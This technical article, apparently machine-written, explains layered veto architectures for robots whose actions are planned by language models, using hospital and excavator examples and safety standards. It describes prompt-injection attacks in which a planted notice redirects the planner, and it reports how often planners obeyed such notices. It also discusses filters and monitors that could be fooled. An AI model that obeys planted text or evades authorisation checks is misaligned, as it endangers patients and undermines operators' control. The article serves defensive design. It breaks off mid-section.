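# Layered veto architectures for robot control: requiring platform authorisation, a capability check and a local safety controller all to permit an action

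## The three layers and the terms used to describe them

A layered veto architecture lets a robot's action reach the motors only if several separate checks all permit it. No check can override another's veto. The three-layer version combines platform authorisation, which is the set of access and operating controls that the maker built into the robot; a capability check, which tests whether somebody granted this particular action; and a local safety controller, which sits on or beside the machine and limits or stops motion based on its own measurements. Interest in these architectures has grown because language models now plan the actions of some robots, and a language model can follow instructions from sources its operator never intended.

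*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital operator who orders a delivery robot to carry a medicine package from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The order lets the robot drive through the public corridor, carry that package and use its obstacle sensors. It does not cover private offices, video recording, other packages or other stations. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice saying that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The robot's planner is a language model that proposes actions but has no authority to carry them out. It treats the notice as a change of orders and plans a route to Station 103.

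The route is safe, since the robot would not hit anyone or break a speed limit. The notice may even be true, but nobody with authority over the delivery has changed its destination.

### What each layer catches

Platform authorisation determines who may currently operate the robot, in which operating mode, and whether the motors may have power. Suppose a technician has switched the robot to maintenance mode and left to fetch a part. The delivery order for Station 101 is still valid and the corridor is empty, so the capability check and the local safety controller would both permit the robot to move. The platform still blocks the move because the delivery service does not control the robot until the technician hands it back.

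The capability check tests whether the robot can perform the proposed action and whether someone granted it for this task, object, place and time. This layer blocks the trip to Station 103 because the destination does not match the order, even though the operator has logged in properly and the way is clear. In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, the operator signs the order cryptographically, and text from the camera can describe the world but cannot alter a signed field. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator signs a new order for Station 103, which makes the same drive acceptable. The medicine is delayed until then, which is a real drawback of this approach.

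Now let the robot head for Station 101 as ordered, and let a patient step out from behind a curtain. The login and the order are as good as they were a second ago, so only the local safety controller can help. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review by the head of the company STATE16, works through the distance that a warehouse robot needs to stop, and the numbers would suit a hospital corridor too:

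$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay before braking starts, $a$ the deceleration and $m$ a margin. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, needs 0.95 m of clearance. If it has only 0.8 m of reliable clearance, it has to slow down or stop, even if it has a good reason to be there.

An experiment with a simulated excavator suggests that even a good safety controller cannot replace the capability check. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) ran 552 attack cases against several versions of the software that passes a planner's commands to the machine. With no checks, 504 unauthorised actions got through, and a check on physical feasibility alone did not reduce that number. A check on the limits of the operator's order reduced it to 240.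 The full system, which also ties each approval to one exact motion and rechecks it at the moment of release, blocked all unauthorised actions and admitted all 120 legitimate cases. The attacks were largely built from motions that the machine could physically perform, so the figures are a poor guide to how often unauthorised actions would get through on a building site. They do show that a physical check does not stop an unauthorised motion that the machine is able to perform.

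Designs divide the layers differently. Chepuri and Srivastava use two gates, and the one that reads the order also covers the robot's identity and the operator's signature. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) comes closer to three layers. On its Astribot S1 robot, the language-model agent may send only structured requests for capabilities, while platform credentials and low-level safety checks stay in software on the robot. The main reason to treat the platform's controls as a separate layer is probably that the robot's manufacturer builds them and ships them with the machine. They apply to a technician with a joystick as much as to a language model.

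### Permission, veto and command

A command tells the robot to move. A permission is a layer's statement that it does not object, and it starts nothing: if all three layers would allow a drive to Station 101 and nobody proposes one, the robot stays parked. A veto, or refusal, is a layer's decision that the action may not go ahead, and one is enough. (The exact rule for combining the answers needs more care than this, mostly over what to do with a late or missing answer.)

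*NavGPT-3* (2026), a navigation system for robots with a language-model planner, keeps these separate using version numbers and a protective-stop flag. Every command carries the version number of the permission under which the planner issued it. When the system revokes or replaces a permission, the number increases and commands with the old number become invalid. An obstacle or a timeout in the control loop can set the protective-stop flag without waiting for the planner, and while the flag is set the motors receive only a stop command. Clearing the flag does not restore the old command, since the robot must first refresh its picture of the surroundings and obtain a new permission. The planner alone decides whether the robot has reached its goal, but it cannot use that decision to override the stop.

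Permission is different from ability, though the two are easy to confuse. *ROSClaw* (2026), which connects language-model agents to robots running the common middleware ROS 2, lets an agent discover what a robot can do but treats the discovery as "informational, not authorization". A separate list sets out which interfaces the agent may use. The hospital robot, for example, has a camera and could record video, but nobody has given it permission to do so for this delivery.

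A permission can also lapse while the robot is acting on it. In the excavator simulations, the operator closed the dumping site after the machine had started its swing. Software that checked authority only at the start then dropped up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil in the closed site. Software that kept checking dropped none if the closure came before the bucket began to empty, and at most 0.33 cubic metres if it came during the dump.

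### Safe states, demands and failure rates

The layers take their terms from safety engineering, which had a vocabulary for protective equipment long before language models. A safety function is a job that protective equipment does against one particular hazard. The definition in the motor-drive standard IEC 61800-5-2, as reproduced by Schneider Electric, requires the function to achieve or maintain a safe state in respect of a specific hazardous event. "Stop before touching a person in the robot's path" would qualify, whereas "keep the robot safe" is too vague to test. *Functional safety and IEC 61508 (2004)*, a basic guide to the main standard in the field, adds that removing a hazard by design comes first. For example, making a delivery robot lighter and slower reduces the protection people need from it.

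The safe state is the condition the protection puts the machine in after a refusal or an interruption. For the hospital robot this will usually be standing still with the brakes on. Choosing a safe state is harder for an excavator with a full bucket. When Heydari Shahna and colleagues froze the target position in mid-swing, the peak torque on the swing drive reached 102% of its nominal limit and the arm took up to 6.3 seconds to settle. With a planned stop, which slows the arm smoothly and curls the bucket back, the figures were 74% and 2.1 seconds. Freezing spilled less when the interruption came during dumping (0.24 cubic metres against 0.33), so the better stop depends on which harm matters more.

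A demand is an occasion when a layer must act because something hazardous has been proposed or has begun. The patient in the corridor is a demand on the local safety controller. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the layer does not act when it should, and the risk reduction factor is one divided by the PFD. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university text from Norway, uses the example of a function with a PFD of 0.005. It fails no more than once in 200 demands, so its risk reduction factor is 200. If a demand arises once a year, the function fails to stop the hazardous event about once in 200 years.

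IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL), with SIL 4 the strictest. Machine builders often use a different scale, the performance level (PL) of ISO 13849, which runs from a to e. According to Lundteigen, machinery has two standards because ISO 13849 was already widely used when IEC 62061, which follows IEC 61508 more closely, came out; builders may choose either. The table lists Lundteigen's SIL bands beside the performance levels that cover the same hourly failure rates in ReeR Safety's *ISO 13849-1,2 Safety of Machinery*.

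| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour | PL with the same hourly rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | b and c |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | d |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | e |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | none |

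PL a, with $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ dangerous failures per hour, is below SIL 1, as is any function with a PFD above 0.1. Lundteigen reports that some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, while railway signalling depends on it.

The PFD column applies only to functions that face, on average, less than one demand a year, such as an emergency valve in a chemical plant. People will step in front of a hospital robot many times a day, so the hourly column applies to its local safety controller. PL d, for instance, means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or roughly 114 years of continuous running.

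Both scales grade a single safety function, not a whole robot. The guide to ISO 13849 from IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers, describes how a designer selects a required performance level (PL) for each safety function. For example, a robot's stop for pedestrians might need PL d, while a limit on its lifting platform might need only PL b.

A SIL requires more than a low failure rate. It also brings requirements for hardware architecture, software development and working procedures, partly because, as Lundteigen notes, PFD and PFH (the hourly measure) do not capture every type of failure. A software mistake is present in every copy from the first day, and component failure statistics will not reveal it. This limits what a designer may claim for a capability check, which is nearly all software. Lundteigen's text uses the 2010 edition of the standard. IEC's *Functional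 safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition's definitions, adds terms for artificial intelligence and for levels of independence.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest form of the layered veto is a set of switches wired in series. For example, an engineer may wire a guard-door contact, an emergency stop and a pressure switch into the circuit that powers a motor. Current flows only if all of them are closed, so opening any one stops the motor, as does a broken wire. No switch can start the motor by itself or override another that is open.

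Lundteigen writes that safety logic ran on simple electromechanical relays before the 1980s. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Engineers could follow a relay circuit by eye, but a software fault might stay hidden for years until certain conditions triggered it, and a program was easier to change than a cabinet of wiring. The first edition of IEC 61508, in 1998, grew out of the effort to answer these doubts, most of which apply more strongly to a language model.

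Three of the eight computer security design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) closely describe a layered veto. Fail-safe defaults means that the system denies access unless it finds a reason to allow it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing access, which prompts complaints, whereas one that lists forbidden things tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object and being suspicious of any shortcut that reuses an earlier answer. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys held by different people or programs, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident or deception is enough to gain access.

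The word "capability" comes from the same literature. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may have access to the object it names, and *ECM Contracts* (2026) traces the permission limits of current robot software back to systems built on such tickets. Saltzer and Schroeder also anticipated the excavator's problem. If an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it, letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off may cause severe disruption. For a file, that disruption is lost work, but interrupting an excavator while its loaded bucket is swinging has mechanical effects that someone has to plan for.

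Language-model planners have revived these ideas because they break an assumption older control systems could make about the source of commands. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, surveyed the standards for connecting laboratory instruments and found that all of them assume a deterministic program whose commands are specified in advance. A language model instead starts from a goal in ordinary language and works out the commands as it goes, using the text and images it receives. Its confidence can't replace a check either. The central point in Or's work is that a model may rate an action as highly probable and appropriate when the map it relies on is out of date, and nothing in its output will reveal the problem.

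Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that training a model to behave safely is not enough. They accept that training improves typical behaviour, but object that if it fails, nothing else stops a bad decision from reaching the motors. They also argue against relying on any single outside check, because a filter on physical motion cannot detect when handing over a knife is dangerous, and software that can reason about the situation is too slow to prevent a collision.

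Outside checks seem to help. *Harnessing Embodied Agents (2026)* reports that RoboGuard, an earlier system that screens a language model's plans before the robot acts, cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. Chepuri and Srivastava tested the hospital kind of attack, in which the plan is safe but unauthorised. Over 240 trials with two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, the planner followed the planted instruction 109 times, and the authorisation gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. The gate's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the gate only has to compare a proposed action with a signed order, and the trials did not include a robot or a simulator. How often the planner followed the planted instruction is the more useful result. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, so the rate may well be lower for a newer planner, but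 it would need to be very close to zero before a designer left out the check.

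## Dividing the hazards among the layers under functional-safety standards

A robot's three veto layers check different things, so for many hazards only one of them has the information needed to prevent harm. In a chemical plant, by contrast, the layers mostly respond to the same problem at successive stages. If the pressure in a vessel rises, the control system tries to lower it. If that fails, an alarm calls the operator, then an automatic shutdown closes the feed, and finally a relief valve opens. Any of these can prevent the same explosion. For a robot, the designer has to find out which layer can act on a given hazard before counting that layer as protection against it.

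The most developed rules for dividing hazards among layers come from IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508. The first edition, IEC 61511-1 (2003), is free to read in the version that India's standards bureau adopted unchanged. A second edition replaced it in 2016.

### From a list of hazards to an assignment

For a robot, clauses 8 and 9 of the standard come down to four steps:

1. List the hazardous events. For each one, record the causes (including human error), the consequences and the likelihood, and cover start-up, maintenance and emergencies as well as normal running.
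2. Mark which layers can detect the event, and what information each would use.
3. Set the risk reduction needed, by dividing how often the event would happen without protection by how often it is tolerable.
4. Assign that reduction to particular layers, and write down the assumptions behind it, such as demand rates and any reliance on people.

The standard leaves step 2 implicit, probably because plant engineers seldom doubt that a pressure switch can detect pressure. For a robot, most of the surprises arise in this step. The results for four hazards of the hospital delivery robot are below.

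| Hazardous event | Platform authorisation | Capability check | Local safety controller | Layers that can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot hits a person in the corridor | No: the login is valid | No: the route matches the order | Yes: it measures distance and speed | 1 |
| The robot enters a private office | No | Yes: the order does not include the office | Only with a keep-out zone and its own position measurement | 1, sometimes 2 |
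| The robot takes the wrong package | No | Yes: the package code does not match the order | No | 1 |
| Someone without authority operates the robot | Yes: login and control ownership | Yes, if orders need a separate signature | No: the motion is safe | 2, or 1 if one device holds both credentials |

Only one of the three layers provides effective protection against two of the four hazards. The same can easily happen with the other two hazards when layers share a device or data source. If a nurse's tablet stays logged in and also stores the signing key, a thief who takes it gets both credentials. In the office case, the capability check and the keep-out zone may both rely on the navigation software's estimate of where the robot is. If that estimate is off by one doorway, both layers permit the robot to drive into the office.

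A hazard that appears to be covered by one layer may not be covered at all. Suppose the planner reads the package label through the camera and passes the code to the capability check. The check then compares the order with the planner's reading of the label, so it will permit the action even if the planner has misread it. The check needs a code from a scanner that the planner cannot influence.

Step 3 needs figures that only the hospital can supply. Say the planner would take a wrong package 20 times a year if nothing stopped it, and the pharmacy will accept one such mistake in five years. The mistakes must then be reduced by a factor of 100, and since only the capability check can detect them, it must provide all of that reduction. If the check is ordinary software, IEC 61511 would allow it a factor of about 10, which leaves two wrong packages a year. The designer could build the check to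 a safety standard, or have the receiving nurse scan the package with separate equipment. Better still, the pharmacist could lock a single addressed package into the robot, so that there is no other package to take. Under both IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, this kind of solution is preferred where practicable.

The target for the collision hazard is an hourly failure rate rather than a risk reduction factor, and the local safety controller has to meet it alone. Multiplying the login system's risk reduction factor into that rate would be an error.

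The table also changes with the operating mode. When a technician drives the robot by joystick during maintenance, there may be no delivery order for the capability check to use, so that mode needs its own table.

### What IEC 61511 requires of the layers

IEC 61511 distinguishes between the basic process control system, which keeps the plant running, and the safety instrumented system, which brings it to a safe state. On the delivery robot, the planner, navigation software and ordinary motor control correspond to the first, and the local safety controller to the second. The capability check could belong to either, depending on its design.

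Two limits apply to a control system that does not meet the standard. Its assumed rate of dangerous failures must be at least one per 100,000 hours, which is about 11 years of continuous running. In the 2003 edition, the risk reduction factor claimed for it as a protection layer must also be below 10, and claiming 10 or more requires designing the control system to the standard. According to a note to this rule, one reason for caution is that part of the control system may also start the hazardous event.

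The first limit is far too generous for a language-model planner. In Chepuri and Srivastava's trials, described earlier, the planner followed a planted instruction in 45% of cases. Planted instructions are much rarer in a real hospital than in those trials, but a designer would still be wise to treat unauthorised proposals as routine events.

The standard also requires an assessment of common-cause failures, both among the protection layers and between those layers and the control system. The assessment has to cover four matters, which carry over to a robot fairly directly:

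- Independence: does the capability check still refuse actions after the planner's computer has crashed?
- Diversity: do two layers that watch the same hazard use different kinds of sensor or different software?
- Physical separation: are they on different boards, with different power supplies?
- Common causes: what single event would disable both? The standard's own example is a deposit that plugs relief valves and sensors alike. On a robot it might be a wrong map or a dirty sensor window.

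Designers cannot complete this assessment at the start. According to a note in clause 8, common causes may not be visible during the first hazard analysis because nobody has designed the protection yet. Designers therefore have to return to the allocation once the design exists. The "sometimes 2" in the table above should stay at 1 until someone has shown where each layer gets its position data.

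Under Clause 11.2, a control system that does not meet the standard must be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety functions. The two may still exchange operating information. In the robot, the local safety controller can therefore report an obstacle to the planner, but the planner must have no way to change the stopping distance.

A stricter rule applies if one system carries out both safety and non-safety functions: all hardware and software that could harm a safety function must meet the requirements for the highest SIL involved. A note extends independence to programming access, so that editing the non-safety software cannot cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. This is a strong argument against running the language-model planner and the obstacle stop on the same computer. Unless the designer can prove that they are independent, the language model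 becomes part of the safety system, and there is no accepted way to develop a language model to SIL 2.

Sharing sensors creates a similar problem. Many mobile robots use one laser scanner both to navigate and to detect people. If the scanner misses a glass door, the navigation software steers towards the door and the protective stop fails to trigger, so the same missed detection creates the hazard and disables the protection against it. IEC 61511 prohibits such sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

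The last requirement is a manual stop, such as an emergency push button, that works independently of the logic solver (the computer that decides when to shut down), unless the safety requirements specification directs otherwise. A delivery robot's red button should therefore cut the motor power through its own circuit. A button that sends a stop request to the robot's software would fail when that software hangs, which is one of the times somebody is likely to press it.

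### What the 2016 edition changed

Engineers had commonly claimed a risk reduction factor of exactly 10 for control systems, although the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 required it to be below 10. The second edition permits 10 or less. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) describes this change as subtle. The more important change limits how many protection layers may run through a control system that does not meet the standard. The designer may claim one such layer if the control system started the event, and two if something else did.

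Ed Marszal, a member of the American committee on these systems, explains the limit in a podcast from his consultancy Kenexis, using the example of a refinery furnace. The furnace heats oil flowing through tubes, which can overheat and burst if the flow stops. Suppose the flow drops because a control loop has failed. The same control system might raise an alarm for the operator and also turn the flame down to a minimum. The designer may count the alarm or the turn-down, but not both, because the failed loop already takes one of the two places. If the flow drops because a pump with its own switch has failed, the designer can count both.

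Marszal bases this on fault-tree analysis, a method of calculating how combinations of component failures lead to an accident. Two layers that share a processor but have separate sensors, input cards, output cards and final devices can reach a combined factor of 100. They cannot reach 1,000, because the shared processor limits the result. A backup controller on hot standby does not count as a second layer, because it takes over only when something detects that the main controller has failed, and it shares firmware and other parts with the main controller.

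On a robot with a language-model planner, the control side starts most hazardous events. By analogy, if the capability check and a plan filter both run as ordinary software on the planner's computer, the designer should count at most one of them as a protection layer. Running two copies of the same capability check improves availability but adds very little protection.

According to IEC's report on the changes (2020), the new edition also adds requirements for anyone who claims a total risk reduction factor above 10,000 from instrumented safeguards. The common-cause assessment may be a reasoned judgement in words below that level, but the designer has to calculate above it. A robot designer can reach 10,000 on paper quite easily by multiplying the factors of three layers (a later section covers when that is legitimate). The report attributes the revision partly to a trend of sharing automation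 systems across several safety functions, whereas the 2003 edition was mainly suited to independent ones; robots share computers, sensors and power supplies more than most plants do.

### When a safeguard counts as an independent layer

Process engineers usually allocate risk reduction through layers of protection analysis (LOPA), in which they take one cause and one consequence at a time and identify the safeguards between them. Marszal mentions seven tests for whether a safeguard qualifies as an independent protection layer. Two concern how reliably it works, and the rest cover whether it is specific to the hazard, independent of the cause and of the other layers, auditable and testable, secure against tampering, and under change control.

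The capability check for wrong packages could pass all of these tests, but only with some care. Its function must be specific, such as "refuses to close the compartment unless the scanned code is in the signed order" rather than "reviews the plan for problems". The separate scanner makes the check independent of the planner. For the audit, a technician can present a wrong package every month and keep the records, which can also be used to assess whether the check fails less than once in ten demands. For security, both the planner and ordinary users must be unable to edit the rules. Robot software seems most likely to fail on change control, since teams may update maps, rules and models every week and each update can invalidate earlier test results.

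Many companies revisit these questions after the analysis, in what Marszal calls independent protection layer (IPL) rationalization. A small group of control engineers takes each claimed layer and checks it against every scenario that relies on it. For the delivery robot, this would reveal that the tablet holds both credentials, because the group would examine the login and the signature together.

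Safeguards that reduce risk by a factor of 10 or less had no consensus standard of their own until late 2025, when the American standard ANSI/ISA-84.91.03 came out. It covers low-integrity protection layers, which are instrumented functions that a company relies on to reduce risk but has not designed as safety instrumented systems. According to Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03*, the standard requires companies to identify, test and document these functions, control changes to them and manage their bypasses. Angela Summers, a co-chair of the committee, said the committee was careful not to write another IEC 61511. She has also worked on accident cases in which an ordinary interlock failed after somebody had bypassed it or managed it badly.

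This is probably the best existing model for a capability check in ordinary software. Compliance is voluntary even in the process industries, and the standard does not govern robots. But it fits a check that people depend on, that nobody has certified, and that stops working without maintenance. Summers recommends starting by listing the functions that a company actually relies on, which for a robot is roughly the table of hazards.

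### The standards that apply to robots

Everything described so far comes from process plants, such as refineries, chemical works and paper mills, and none of it binds robot builders. The standards for industrial robots are the two parts of ISO 10218:2025, which rely on ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 for the control systems that carry out safety functions. These standards rate each safety function separately, from the sensor through the logic to the switch that cuts the power. They do not have the designer divide a total risk reduction among layers, as LOPA does.

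DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers, lists what a designer must now specify for each function, including the event that triggers it, the required reaction, the performance level, the permitted response time, the operating modes in which it is active, the expected demand rate and the interfaces with the rest of the machine's control system. EN ISO 13849-1 covers only functions demanded more than once a year. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), the current edition of IEC 62061 apart from later amendments, is also written mainly for high or continuous demand. The tables in both standards therefore have no counterpart to the plant engineer's cap of 10, which concerns the chance of failure on a single demand.

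ISO 13849-1 also separates control from safety, but in a different form. According to ANSI's *ISO 13849-1:2023*, the standard applies only to the safety-related part of a control system, so the designer has to draw a boundary around that part and specify what crosses it. The standard includes a subsection on common-cause failures. Standards for particular types of machine, such as ISO 10218, set out which safety functions a machine needs and how well they must perform, which ISO 13849-1 does not.

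The platform authorisation layer contains both ordinary software and safety functions. Under ISO 13849-1:2023, if selecting an operating mode switches safety functions on or off, the selection is itself a safety function. ISO 10218-1:2025 also lists "single-point-of-control" among the safety functions. A login screen can therefore remain ordinary software, but the mechanism that stops the delivery service from moving the robot while a technician has control of it needs a performance level. ISO 13849-1:2023 also requires designers to limit remote access by default, so that a remote user cannot endanger someone who has entered the hazard zone unnoticed.

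The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d for nearly every safety function, with a category 3 structure, in which a single fault does not disable the function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the 2025 edition instead sets a default for each function. The default is PL d for the protective stop, which sensors trigger when a person comes too close, and for the function that limits reduced speed to 250 mm per second. The emergency stop needs only PL c, perhaps because somebody has to be there to press it. Designers can depart from the defaults after a more thorough risk assessment. Very weak robots form a separate class, for which PL b is usually enough.

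According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, a manufacturer can also meet the PL d requirement with SIL 2 and either tolerance of one hardware fault or fewer than $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour. That limit is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 258 years of continuous running, and is a little over twice as strict as the limit of the SIL 2 band. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20 required safety functions in the standard's first part, compared with a few in 2011, and reports that every manufacturer has gaps to close. Since 7 September 2026, following the standard has given manufacturers a presumption of conformity with the corresponding safety requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive.

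The hospital robot, however, falls outside ISO 10218. The standard excludes healthcare robots, service robots in places open to the public, and the hazards of a mobile platform's movement. Even in a closed warehouse, it would cover an arm mounted on the robot but not the driving. The closest match is ISO 13482. Its current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), deals with personal care robots and suits a medicine cart poorly. A revision will extend it to service robots in professional use, and in mid-2026 ISO had a final draft in the approval phase.

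The earlier public draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), matches the four hazards in the table more closely than any of the other standards. It has clauses on collisions, localisation and navigation, limits on the robot's operating space, autonomous decisions, and protection against unauthorised use. An annex sets binding performance requirements for the safety functions. However, the draft excludes driverless industrial trucks, which have their own standard (ISO 3691-4), and medical devices. A designer has to decide which of these categories the cart belongs to before looking up any performance level.

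Even then, the allocation table will contain hazards that no performance level covers. IEC 62061 applies only to risks that arise directly from the machine's own hazards, and the draft of ISO 13482 is mainly about the safety of people. A robot that enters a private office invades someone's privacy, and one that brings the wrong medicine may harm a patient without touching anyone. The hospital has to set its own targets for these events. If the forbidden room contained a magnetic-resonance scanner, which can pull steel objects across the room, entering it would be a machine hazard, and a keep-out function on the local safety controller would need a rating.

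Cybersecurity is the least developed part of these standards. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is the first to include cybersecurity requirements, and it covers cybersecurity only where it affects the safety of industrial robots. ISO 13849-1 warns that security can affect safety functions but leaves the subject to other documents. IEC 62061 has a short subclause on security but refers readers to a technical report for specific measures. In the process industry, IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment since 2016. Derbyshire points out that it requires designers to identify threats but doesn't specify what they must do about them in later phases, and he recommends following the security standard IEC 62443 in those phases.

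The hazard of an unauthorised operator has no usable failure rate. A relay's past failures predict its future ones because it fails at random, whereas an intruder looks for a weakness and, once they find it, uses it every time. For this hazard's row of the table, a list of the attacks that the login and the signature each resist is more informative than a risk reduction factor.

### How much credit a language-model filter deserves

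Some designs add a second language model that reads the planner's proposals and refuses those it considers unsafe. Published results can be used to calculate an apparent risk reduction factor for such a filter. RoboGuard's results, for example, give a factor of about 37.

The process-plant rules do not allow the filter a risk reduction factor of 37, because it does not meet a safety standard and is therefore capped at 10. The filter must also be independent of the cause of the hazard, which is usually the planner. If the filter and planner use models from the same family, or both read the text that misled the planner, one well-written notice on a wall may deceive both. The test set also does not measure a failure rate, because it contains only attacks that somebody had already thought of.

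DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1:2023 contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. That section therefore gives designers no way to show that a language model has reached PL b, let alone PL d.

The best argument for giving a filter some credit is that it might block a dangerous handover that the order and the speed limits both allow, such as the knife handover in Kim and colleagues' example. The robot would be less safe if designers left the filter out because nobody can certify it.

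It makes sense to install the filter but give it no credit for any hazard that could injure someone. For lesser hazards, such as entering the wrong office, claiming a risk reduction factor of up to 10 could be defensible if the filter uses a different model from the planner, never sees untrusted text, stays on a fixed version, and has passed tests on that hazard. The designer must also avoid counting the filter twice. If the hospital measures how often bad proposals reach the capability check while the filter is running, the measured demand rate already includes the filter's contribution.

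## Writing the rule that combines the layers' answers

Once each hazard has a layer that can act on it, the robot still needs a rule that turns three answers into one decision. Let $P$, $C$ and $L$ be the answers of platform authorisation, the capability check and the local safety controller to a proposed action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$. Each is 1 if the layer permits the action and 0 otherwise. The rule is a logical AND:

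$$\text{Exec}(s,a,t) = P(s,a,t) \wedge C(s,a,t) \wedge L(s,a,t)$$

The same rule can be written with sets. Each layer permits some set of actions, and the robot may carry out only those that lie in all three:

$$A_{\text{exec}} = A_P \cap A_C \cap A_L$$

In the hospital example, the drive to Station 103 is in $A_P$ and $A_L$ but not in $A_C$, so it is outside the intersection and the robot stays where it is.

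### What follows from the rule

Adding a layer can shrink the set of permitted actions but never enlarge it, because every layer must permit an action before the robot can take it. A designer can therefore add an unproven layer, such as a language-model filter, without letting through anything that the other layers block. However, the new layer may also block good actions. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 2% of good actions, the robot loses between 2% and 6% of them, depending on how often the layers block the same ones.

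The order of the checks does not change the result, provided all the answers concern the same action in the same state. If one layer takes two seconds to answer, the earlier answers are based on a state that is two seconds old (a later section deals with stale approvals). Chepuri and Srivastava put authorisation before physical safety to avoid wasting computation on actions that nobody authorised, and note that the reverse order would also work.

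A missing answer counts as a refusal. Chepuri and Srivastava's design rejects an action if a field is missing, the state information is out of date or the policy checker crashes. Software tends to treat a missing answer as permission when layers send vetoes instead of permissions. If the motor controller moves unless it receives a "no", cutting the cable lets it move as if all three layers had given permission.

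An OR is legitimate inside a layer. For example, an operator may sign an order that allows either of two corridors, as long as the planner does not add a third. An OR between layers would let one layer's approval replace another's, so an action could proceed without every layer permitting it.

Or's rule is an AND of seven components, including the validity of the state estimate, timing and the availability of a fallback. A designer can group these into the three layers without changing which actions are permitted, because grouping the terms of an AND doesn't change its result. However, the components don't count as separate protection layers if they all run on one computer.

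Control engineers studied rules like this long before language models. The supervisor in supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham introduced in the 1980s, has the same power as a veto layer. It runs alongside a machine and restricts the machine only by disabling some of the events that the supervisor can control, as *On a Distributed Computation of Supervisors in Modular Supervisory Control* (2016) describes.

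Several supervisors may each let the machine finish its work and yet block it when they act together. Suppose the local safety controller won't let the delivery robot through a doorway with its lifting platform raised, and the capability check allows the platform to be lowered only at Station 101, beyond the door. Each rule is sensible, but together they prevent the delivery. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) gives conditions under which such conflicts cannot occur, one of which is that no two requirements restrict the same event. Veto layers break that condition by design, since all of them restrict motion. The designer therefore has to check for deadlocks, for instance by simulating every routine job with all the rules in force.

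### Stopping and restarting

Negating the rule gives its mirror image:

$$\neg\,\text{Exec} = \neg P \vee \neg C \vee \neg L$$

Moving needs every layer, and stopping needs only one.

Stopping must therefore not require permission. If it did, a crashed capability check would count as denying permission to stop, and the robot would keep driving. The stop needs a route to the motors or brakes that works without approval from any layer.

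Reaching some safe states takes more than cutting the power. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorising a small set of emergency actions in advance: stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. Unlike the others, returning to a safe position requires the robot to travel, and it could hit someone or enter the wrong room on the way. Attackers can also target this action, and one of the paper's attack templates uses a false emergency to order the robot to stop, wait or go back to base. The safest reading is that platform authorisation and the capability check approve this journey in advance, under narrow conditions, while the local safety controller still limits it as it would any other.

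A stop may also take time to compute. Heydari Shahna and colleagues' excavator software tries stopping times from 0.5 to 8 seconds and uses the first that keeps the arm within its limits. The loaded simulations paused the machine while the search ran, but a real excavator would keep swinging. The guarantee also applies only when the search finds a stop. A real machine would need a simpler stop, prepared beforehand, for when the search is slow or fails.

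Every layer must permit the robot to restart. Once the patient has left the corridor, the local safety controller no longer blocks the robot, but in the meantime a technician may have taken control of it or the delivery deadline may have passed. In the excavator simulations, when the dumping site reopens, the software plans a new dump from rest and has to get a new approval for it, rather than resuming the interrupted one.

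*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that rejects every later action once it has halted a task, so nothing the planner proposes can undo the halt.

The drawback is that anyone who can trigger a single veto can keep the robot idle. Chepuri and Srivastava list this among the attacks on a robot, but their proofs do not cover it.

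### The dual-gate theorem

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that the AND rule protects a whole sequence of actions. Their version has two gates, $G_A$ for authorisation and $G_S$ for physical safety. A trace is the record of what the robot did and the states it passed through:

$$\tau = (s_0, a_1, s_1, a_2, \dots, a_\ell, s_\ell)$$

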